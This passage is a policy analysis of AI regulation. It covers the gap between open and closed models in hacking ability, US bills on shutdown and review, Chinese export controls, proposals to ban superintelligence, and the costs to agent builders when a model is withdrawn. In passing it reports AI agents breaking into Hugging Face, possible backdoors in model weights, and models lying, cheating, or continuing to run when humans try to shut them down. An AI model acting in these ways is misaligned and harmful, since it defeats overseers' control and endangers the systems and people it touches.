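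Open models may trail closed ones by even more than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. It also can't score models that closed developers have finished but not released.

AISI measured hacking ability by giving models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and having them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the network attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The network result is weaker evidence because AISI used fewer tests, and the networks had no defenders.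 AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The trend in these figures is unclear. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, while Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had grown slightly from its 2023–2025 average of three months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

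A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in what models can do. When the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3 together in July, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in about half the cases. Those models had benefited from an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI warns that its four-to-seven-month figure doesn't predict when open models will make the same jump.

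### How long a restriction can matter

Suppose officials hold back a hosted model at the start of January because it is unusually good at hacking. If open models stay four to seven months behind hosted ones, a comparable model will become available for anyone to download sometime between May and August. Criminals can then use the open model, and the restriction mostly inconveniences customers who obey it.

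Those months, which AISI calls preparation time, could still be valuable if defenders use the restricted model to find and repair flaws. If defenders couldn't use the model until a 60-day government review was over, the review would take up between a quarter and a half of that time.

Defenders also have to get security fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

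A restriction might lengthen the gap too. Some Chinese developers have used fake accounts to distil American models, according to a congressional report described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They couldn't copy a model this way without access to it. Nobody has shown how much of their progress depends on this copying, so the gap may not grow by many months.

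### Would the bills in Congress ban publication?

A law can effectively ban publishing weights without mentioning them if it assumes that the developer stays in control of the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Developers can shut down their own servers but not copies that other people run, so publishing a covered model would break the law if this duty extended to every copy. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. Publication would have remained legal, but developers would have been unable to shut down a copy held by a criminal.

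The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review models before release. The NSA might recommend a filter that blocks requests for malicious code, which could be enough for a hosted model. But anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the filter, so the reviewers would have to judge it without safeguards. If they found it too dangerous, the developer would have to remove the model's ability to write malicious code or keep the weights private. Removing that ability would be difficult, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one.

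The bill would also let a developer release a model if the NSA missed its deadline. That risk is tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it the next day if someone finds a problem, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. Congress could let the developer host the model once the deadline passed but require the NSA to finish its review before the developer publishes the weights.

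A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would also require choosing whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards. Such rules could still allow open models that are harmless without safeguards. They would probably ban publishing a model that is acceptable only because its developer monitors it, which may soon describe most frontier models.

Bills that rely on stopping a model after release would be weakest against models whose weights are published. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic's draft would let a judge suspend a model's release or use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary do something similar, and an order would normally cover fine-tuned versions too. An American agent builder might then have to stop using a copy that still worked, while a criminal abroad kept using theirs. Officials would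 therefore have a strong reason to act before publication, when they would have less evidence.

None of these bills could stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing a model in China.

### Keeping Chinese models out of government

Congress has more power over who uses Chinese models in the United States. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. It builds on a 2025 proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have required agencies to get special approval to use AI from companies such as DeepSeek (MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*). The FIREWALL Act will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3 unless it passes first.

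The usual argument for such a ban is that the models may have hidden behaviour. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who wants to extend a ban to government contractors, warned that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that audits offer only limited assurance, according to Semafor. Running a model on an American server addresses the worry about sending data to China, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights.

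The FIREWALL Act would affect companies that build agents when they sell to federal agencies. A company whose claims agent runs on Kimi K3 could keep selling it to private insurers, but would need a version on another base model to sell to a federal agency. It could be hard to tell which products the Act covers. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, according to the congressional report. If "relies on" includes models derived from a Chinese model, an agency might have to trace the origins of the models in all the AI software it buys.

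The report, released in November by two Republican House committee chairmen, goes further and recommends removing Chinese models from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. It also found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families. A complete ban looks unrealistic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that banning China's open models is "ultimately impossible", as quoted by Slashdot.

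### China's own export controls

China may restrict the supply itself. On October 16 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, and the draft does cover model weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

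- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models also trained on "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked.

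The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a builder could keep using its copy of Kimi K3 even though the model is above the size threshold. ChinaTalk points out that this gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their next models before the rule is final. Once it is final, exports of open-source AI would get simpler treatment, such as automatic licensing. The columnist Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, but isn't doing so now.

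Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not cover using a Chinese model through an API or an app. The American order in June did almost the reverse, cutting foreigners off from hosted models. But deploying a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export under the Chinese controls, which could affect builders who rent Chinese models from a host in their own country.

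China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about protecting intellectual property. Either way, a company that built its agents on a Chinese model to avoid depending on US government decisions may have to wait for the Chinese government to decide whether it can get the next version.

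### Should anyone publish a dangerous model?

Supporters argue that open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models should be safer because many people can examine them, and that companies need models that no supplier can take away. AISI's researchers use open weights for some of their safety work.

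Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't, and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His point about speed is persuasive because a hospital has to test a fix before installing it, while a criminal needs only one attack to work. But a hosted model could have helped Hugging Face only if the provider's filters allowed the work. Giving verified defenders access to less restricted hosted models, as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber does, would meet part of this need without publishing any weights.

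That wouldn't help a builder who wants a cheap model that nobody can withdraw. Several of the politicians who want to keep Chinese models out also want more American open models, and a committee aide told CNBC that companies shouldn't have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. An American developer offering an alternative would have to publish a model good enough to compete with Kimi K3, which has completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

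## Proposals to prohibit the most powerful models altogether

Some scientists, campaigners and members of Congress want to prohibit developers from building more powerful models, which licensing laws and shutdown orders usually still allow.

People who want to "pause AI" can mean different things. A ban on superintelligence would forbid building systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task, but would still allow better versions of today's models. A training pause would stop all new models above a certain size until some condition was met. An agreed slowdown would let developers keep improving their models, with more time between generations. In principle, companies could keep selling their existing models under all three.

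### Two open letters and a draft treaty

In 2023 an open letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused, but the labs did not stop. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which explains the bill, quotes the 2023 letter in support of it. The bill's pause would be more indirect than the letter's, since developers could still train models in the data centres they already had.

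A second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It has more than 71,000 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right. The statement probably attracted such a mixed group partly because it is short. It does not specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would detect a lab breaking it.

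Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale, but people could keep using R1.

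The treaty would therefore pause training to support a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the training limit well below the largest models because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous one. They expect the pause to last until researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI, even if that takes decades. They concede that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

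### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, Sanders announced his own proposal to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that he introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to the same article. Both bills are in committee and have the same January 3 deadline as the others.

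The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The pause would cover "advanced" systems, which the House version generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's limit. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that hadn't already been released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The pause could last years, because the department could take that long to staff fully.

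A licensing system would follow, requiring developers to submit plans before building an advanced model and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their permission to operate.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to make the ban and pause their top priority from the first day of the next Congress, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill. Khanna's bill would prohibit models that can improve themselves until certain safeguards are in place, according to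 Crowell & Moring. A new group called Irreplaceable has launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, AP reported in December.

Trump is firmly opposed. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He uses the word for AI in general. Some people who worry about superintelligence also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed.

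### The people who want a slower pace

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Because the request is for the ability to slow down, someone could sign it without believing that development should slow down yet.

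*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, presents his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to that risk. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would track how much AI research models can do on their own, and could ask developers for internal figures on work that no human had reviewed. The bill wouldn't slow AI development, but governments would need this kind of information before they could agree on how fast it should proceed.

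In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally, according to the news agency ANI. Models would keep getting more capable under this plan.

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban disagree about whether developers can approach superintelligence safely one step at a time. Pacing makes sense if developers learn from each new model how to control the next. Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone would recognise the last safe step before taking it.

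### Why testing may come too late

Scher and colleagues start from the fact that developers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them why the model made a choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers still can't fully stop their models from lying to users or cheating at tasks, which should be far easier than controlling something smarter than its makers. People might be unable to correct even the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

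Testing a model before release doesn't prevent harm if the model is already dangerous during the test, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control every copy and what people do with it. Scher and colleagues would rather stop the training, which requires a lot of equipment and is easier to detect.

In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill's sponsors also cite Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and similar statements by Meta and OpenAI. They say none of these companies has taken meaningful steps to honour its promises, a claim that is harder to defend now that Anthropic has postponed a training run.

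This is a good argument that nobody can currently guarantee control. Whether that justifies a ban depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and the estimates are mostly informed guesses. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They were judging a technology that doesn't exist yet, so their answers aren't conclusive. But a government doesn't need to be nearly certain to take a risk of extinction seriously.

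### Writing a definition that a court could use

The bill's definition of the systems it covers has already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models already on sale might have met that test. By September 23, the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

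This is narrower, but it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert, or how to count domains. Developers would reasonably want to know both, because they could face 20 years in prison. It also isn't easy to test safely whether a system could disempower humanity.

Supporters can answer that the bill also relies on things officials can check, such as computing power. But a fixed computing threshold gets weaker with time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 1.1 × 10^24. The new secretary could adjust the threshold annually, and would have to keep lowering it to hold models at the same level of ability.

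The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, helping to design weapons and modifying the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring list others, such as getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. Testers can look for all of these, but current models already show some of them, so a strict reading of the bill could remove models that people use every day.

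Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but the new department could order a potentially dangerous system modified or disabled. The sponsors might be content if developers removed the dangerous abilities. If so, the bill should say so clearly, because otherwise it would be much more disruptive than its title suggests.

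### Could anyone verify a ban?

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The draft treaty would require countries to find their existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep any group larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility.

The number is so small because even 16 chips could reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in about two years, by a rough calculation assuming each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. After a year of improvements in algorithms, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight months. After several more years, an ordinary computer might be enough.

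The treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as the training itself. The research restriction is the treaty's least attractive feature. It is also much harder to verify, because a researcher can develop ideas at home without the chips that inspectors would count. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but reply that a company controlling a superintelligence could give a few people far more power. They may be right, but the same concern about concentrated power is a reason to put strict limits on the inspectors too.

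### Rival countries

Trump argues that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America is ahead of China. A country that stopped alone could lose its lead without preventing others from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

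The Sanders-Casar bill would pause American development first and direct the government to seek international agreements. Casar has acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement, which is a serious objection. A pause could help negotiations by showing that the United States was serious, or it could leave China with less reason to make concessions.

The treaty avoids this problem only if nearly every country joins and none cheats for long. It would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and allow members to disrupt a dangerous project if those measures failed. The closest precedent, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained nuclear weapons. If even one superintelligence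 would be too many, as Scher and colleagues say, an AI treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one.

### What people would give up

Casar says his bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs. The treaty would also allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But some benefits may depend on general models getting better. If prohibiting a stronger model delayed a cure by five years, people would die as a result.

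Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful abilities, but think the loss is justified because a delay, unlike extinction, can end. This argument is persuasive for someone who puts the danger near 10% and expects the ban to hold. It is much weaker for someone who thinks the danger is tiny or expects a secret project to build the system anyway.

### Building agents on a model that stops improving

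The effects of a ban at a fixed level on agent builders mostly have to be inferred. DXC could keep processing insurance claims with the Claude models it already uses, but its agents would no longer improve through the release of better models from Anthropic. To improve them, DXC would have to work on the scaffold, adding better tools, clearer rules and more automatic checks. Its competitors would be limited to the same base models, so a good scaffold or an unusual collection of claims data would probably become more valuable.

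The House bill would make that data harder to use because, as The Standard describes it, nobody could fine-tune a covered model during the pause. A builder could still give the model relevant documents as it worked, or fine-tune a smaller model below the threshold. Developers might also have trouble repairing their models, since retraining Fable to resist a new jailbreak would presumably count as modifying it, though adding a separate filter might not. The bill would need an exception for safety fixes to let developers correct a model's weaknesses during the pause.

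The sponsors' September 3 definition included systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. If that wording remains, a company whose scaffold makes an existing model much more capable could bring that model under the ban without changing its weights.

The draft treaty would restrict small fine-tuning jobs less if it counted them separately from the original training. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes roughly 4 × 10^19 operations, far below the level that requires monitoring. Running a large open model could be harder. Kimi K3 would need at least 18 H100s, so a company hosting its own copy on them would exceed the limit of 16 and have to move it to a monitored facility.

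## What happens to an agent when its base model is delayed, limited or withdrawn

Delaying a new model does not immediately harm an agent, which keeps running on its current model. Withdrawing the model an agent runs on can stop it halfway through a task. Limits on who may use a model, or on what it will answer, are more disruptive than a delay but less disruptive than a withdrawal, and can be harder to notice.

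### When a new model comes late

A builder whose next base model is under review has to wait for the new model's improvements. Fenwick points out that if the next release fixes a known flaw, companies may have to live with the flaw for another month, and smaller ones may have to take engineers off other projects to work around it. A builder can also miss a deadline if it has promised customers a feature that only the new model can run. Fenwick advises against product plans that assume a model will be available on its first day.

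The lead on Epoch AI's index of general ability has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July. A 30-day review would take up about 60% of a seven-week lead, and a 60-day review would last longer than the lead itself. If only one developer had to wait 60 days, a rival could well overtake its model before any customer had used it.

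How much a new model improves on the old one matters more to an agent builder than which model leads. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 30-day delay holds builders back by about 1.2 points and a 60-day delay by about 2.3. Epoch AI scores Fable 5 at 161.0 and Opus 4.8 at 158.3, so builders who fell back from Fable to Opus 4.8 in June lost 2.7 points, slightly more than they would have lost to a 60-day review. Both scores have error margins of several points, so the comparison is rough. An average can also hide gains in the one ability that a builder is waiting for.

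### When only selected firms get access

When only selected companies get a new model, a builder left off the list has to wait, as it would for a late release, but some of its rivals may already have the model. A builder on the list may be unable to use the model to serve customers who aren't on it. When the Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 in June, the exemption covered named organisations and their foreign employees, but didn't clearly cover everyone those organisations served.

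Under similar terms, an approved builder might have to run its agent on the restricted model for some customers and on an older model for the rest. Two insurers could then get different answers about the same kind of claim, and the builder would have to test every change to its scaffold on both models. It would also have to keep the older version ready for its approved customers, in case officials changed the list.

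### When the same model gets stricter safeguards

Stricter safeguards, such as the filter in place when Fable returned in July, are easy to miss because the model's name stays the same. A chatbot user can rephrase a blocked question, but an agent may hit the filter many steps into a job with nobody watching.

If an agent's scaffold doesn't detect a refusal, it may save the refusal as the answer or repeat the request until the job runs out of time or money. A scaffold that handles the refusal properly can send the step to another model, but later steps then build on a weaker model's work.

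Rare false alarms add up over a long task. If a filter wrongly blocked one request in 500, it would interrupt about one in ten tasks of 50 steps. An agent that reads claims letters might never trigger a cybersecurity filter, while one that repairs software could trigger it often. Asking the developer for a version of the model that won't change may not help, because the developer can still change the filter around it.

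### When a model disappears

When Fable went offline in June, companies that used it through an intermediary also lost access. Vercel, whose AI Gateway service passes requests to models from different developers, suspended Fable for all users and said it didn't know "if or when" access would return, according to devtake.

Sending an agent's next request to another model is easier than having that model finish a task already under way. Suppose an insurer's agent loses its model after approving a repair and telling the garage to start, but before recording the approval. If the agent restarts the task on a new model, it may approve the repair twice. If it continues from where it stopped, the new model needs information about what the old one did. The builder therefore needs a record of completed actions, stored outside the model, and a safeguard that stops the agent from repeating them.

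Some of the old model's work can't be moved to another company's model. OpenAI's API can preserve a model's reasoning between steps, but customers don't see that reasoning, so the replacement would get only the visible record.

A builder that has promised to process claims within a certain time could start breaching its contract the day it loses access to its model. A guide in the National Law Review warned that switching models quickly may break other promises, including limits on how the builder handles customers' data.

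### What a slightly worse model costs

A fallback model that is slightly less accurate at each step can make an agent much less likely to finish a long task. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to process a claim, and any mistake ruins the run. If its usual model gets each step right 99% of the time, the agent finishes with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. With a fallback model that gets each step right 98% of the time, that probability falls to 0.98^50, or about 36%.

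If each run costs $2 and the builder repeats failed runs until one succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is $2 divided by the probability that a run succeeds. That comes to $3.31 with the usual model and $5.49 with the fallback. If the fallback is 20% cheaper per run, a finished task still costs $4.39. The fallback would have to be about 40% cheaper per run to match the usual model's cost per finished task.

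This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, that the agent never recovers from one, that a failed run costs as much as a successful one, and that somebody notices the failure. Real agents depart from these assumptions, so the true cost may be higher or lower. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 642 tasks from real software projects. The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful one. If failed runs cost twice as much as successful ones, the figures of $3.31 and $5.49 rise to $4.61 and $8.98. In the same tests, the task itself explained about a third of the variation in whether a run succeeded, so an agent that fails a hard task may fail it again for the same reason.

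When an agent fails on a claim, many companies would pass it to a person instead of running the agent again. If that person's time cost $20 per claim, the average claim would cost $9.90 with the usual model and $14.32 with the cheaper fallback. Most of that cost is the person's time, so a lower model price barely reduces the total.

Checking for errors can greatly change the result. Suppose the scaffold checks every step, catches 80% of the mistakes and lets the model retry those steps once, which adds 25% to the price of a run.

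| | Usual model (99% per step) | Fallback model (98% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a run | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Runs that finish | 61% | 36% |
| Cost of a finished task | $3.31 | $4.39 |
| Price of a run with checks | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Runs that finish with checks | 90% | 81% |
| Cost of a finished task with checks | $2.77 | $2.48 |

With checks, the fallback is the cheaper way to finish a task, although it still fails about twice as often. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and how close a builder can get to it depends on the work. Software usually comes with tests that an agent can run. In Dan and colleagues' study, agents that ran tests after their last change had roughly double the odds of solving the task. It is harder to check automatically whether a letter to an injured worker is fair and accurate.

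### How much depends on the model, and how much on the scaffold

Losing a base model matters less if a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives models unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, offers some evidence that a scaffold can do this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on two harnesses (roughly, scaffolds). The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

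Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, achieved at different reasoning-effort settings. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and the Provider Adapter run cost about a third less.

The choice of model made an even bigger difference. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people wrongly compared this figure with Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on retained reasoning and condensed histories raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted its model to look better, but its explanation makes sense, since Sol had been forgetting its plans after every move. Even so, Sol scored well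 below Astra when Sol had the better harness and Astra the worse one, though they played different sets of games. A builder that lost Astra and had to use Sol for work like this couldn't make up the difference by improving its harness.

These games reward memory, so they may exaggerate the effect of a harness that helps a model remember. Coding tests show smaller effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model when the models are about equally good. It cites results from the original SWE-Bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

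Dan and colleagues have since repaired or removed 480 of that benchmark's 731 tasks, so the older scores are less reliable. On the corrected version, they ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. Changing the scaffold moved GLM-5.3's score by only 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but moved the score of a weaker model, Inkling, by 7.5. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solved around 96% of the tasks, so a scaffold could do little to improve their scores. It could still affect cost, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in investment-banking work, where the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

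*Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software agents, found that complex harnesses generally help less as models improve. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research, three models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings. A large enough change of model can also affect performance more than most harnesses do. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 within one harness raised the score on a coding benchmark from 49.0% to 73.2%.

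The biggest risk for a builder who has to change models quickly is probably that the new model will work poorly in the existing harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but only 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point between harnesses, so a builder might prefer a slightly weaker fallback that works almost anywhere.

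The fit between model and scaffold also affects how well an agent follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct. A Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when the scaffold included a reviewer, handling 93.6% of cases correctly, but the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy, at 82.1%. The differences between models ranked next to each other were within the margin of error, but a bank would still want to repeat its own tests before changing the model or the scaffold.

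### Two companies that had to switch

Model developers retire old models regularly, so builders have some practice at replacing them. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, which sells a search tool for company databases, moved off GPT-4-32k. Each customer question triggers an average of 33 model calls. With its prompts unchanged, Tursio's product passed 98% of its tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5, down from 100% on the old model.

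Some of the new failures came from GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally. For example, when a question was about a trend "over time", the old model had put the results in date order without being told to, and GPT-4.1 often didn't. GPT-4.5 sometimes produced output in a format that Tursio's software couldn't read. Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and more examples, and got back to 100% on GPT-4.1. With a drop to 98%, an agent that had to get 50 such operations right in a row would finish only 36% of the time.

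The other company is Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly helping call-centre staff. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) explains that Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku. The company first excluded models that failed its internal checks on matters such as privacy, cost and licensing. It then dropped two OpenAI open-weight models because they couldn't reliably produce the required format, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was too slow. It dropped others, including Amazon's Nova Micro, over the accuracy of their answers.

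Verint needed two replacement models, Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for reading files. It expected the service to be faster, cheaper and at least as good as before. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and trying to improve it by hand or automatically brought no clear overall gain.

Other research on moving prompts between models is mixed, so a builder can't tell in advance whether a prompt will help, do harm or make no difference on a new model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers improved the average result on chess puzzles and 16 made it worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that a system prompt tuned for one model usually made no difference or did harm on another, with an average accuracy loss of 1.4% on a language test.

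Verint and Tursio both had an easier job than a builder whose model is suddenly withdrawn. Verint was replacing an old, small model, so most of the alternatives were better, but a builder that loses the newest Claude may have to move to a worse model. Both companies' products answer questions, while an agent takes actions that someone may have to undo. Both companies also had warning. Tursio had a year's notice for its first model and three months for the next, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

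### Which precautions are worth paying for

A builder can keep its product on a fixed version of a model with almost no effort, by naming the exact version in its software instead of asking for the latest one. In June, this would have kept a product on Opus 4.8, so it would never have depended on Fable. Fixing the version doesn't prevent a withdrawal, though, and the builder still has to move when the developer retires that version. Casey and colleagues say this has been happening about once a year.

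A builder also needs its own test set, because a public benchmark won't show whether a new model can calculate an injured worker's wages under a particular state's law. Tursio drew up 110 questions based on its customers' real ones. Running 200 test claims at $2 each would cost $400 per model, so most of the expense is paying experts to decide the right answers. With 200 claims, a builder could easily tell a model that finishes 61% of them from one that finishes 36%, but couldn't reliably tell 97% from 95%, because chance alone could produce a gap that size.

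The most valuable precaution is probably a second model that the builder has already tested with its scaffold. An older model from the same developer is the easiest to prepare and would have been enough in June, but it wouldn't help if an order covered all of that developer's models. A model from another company would also protect against such an order, but the builder may have to maintain a second set of prompts and do without features such as preserved reasoning.

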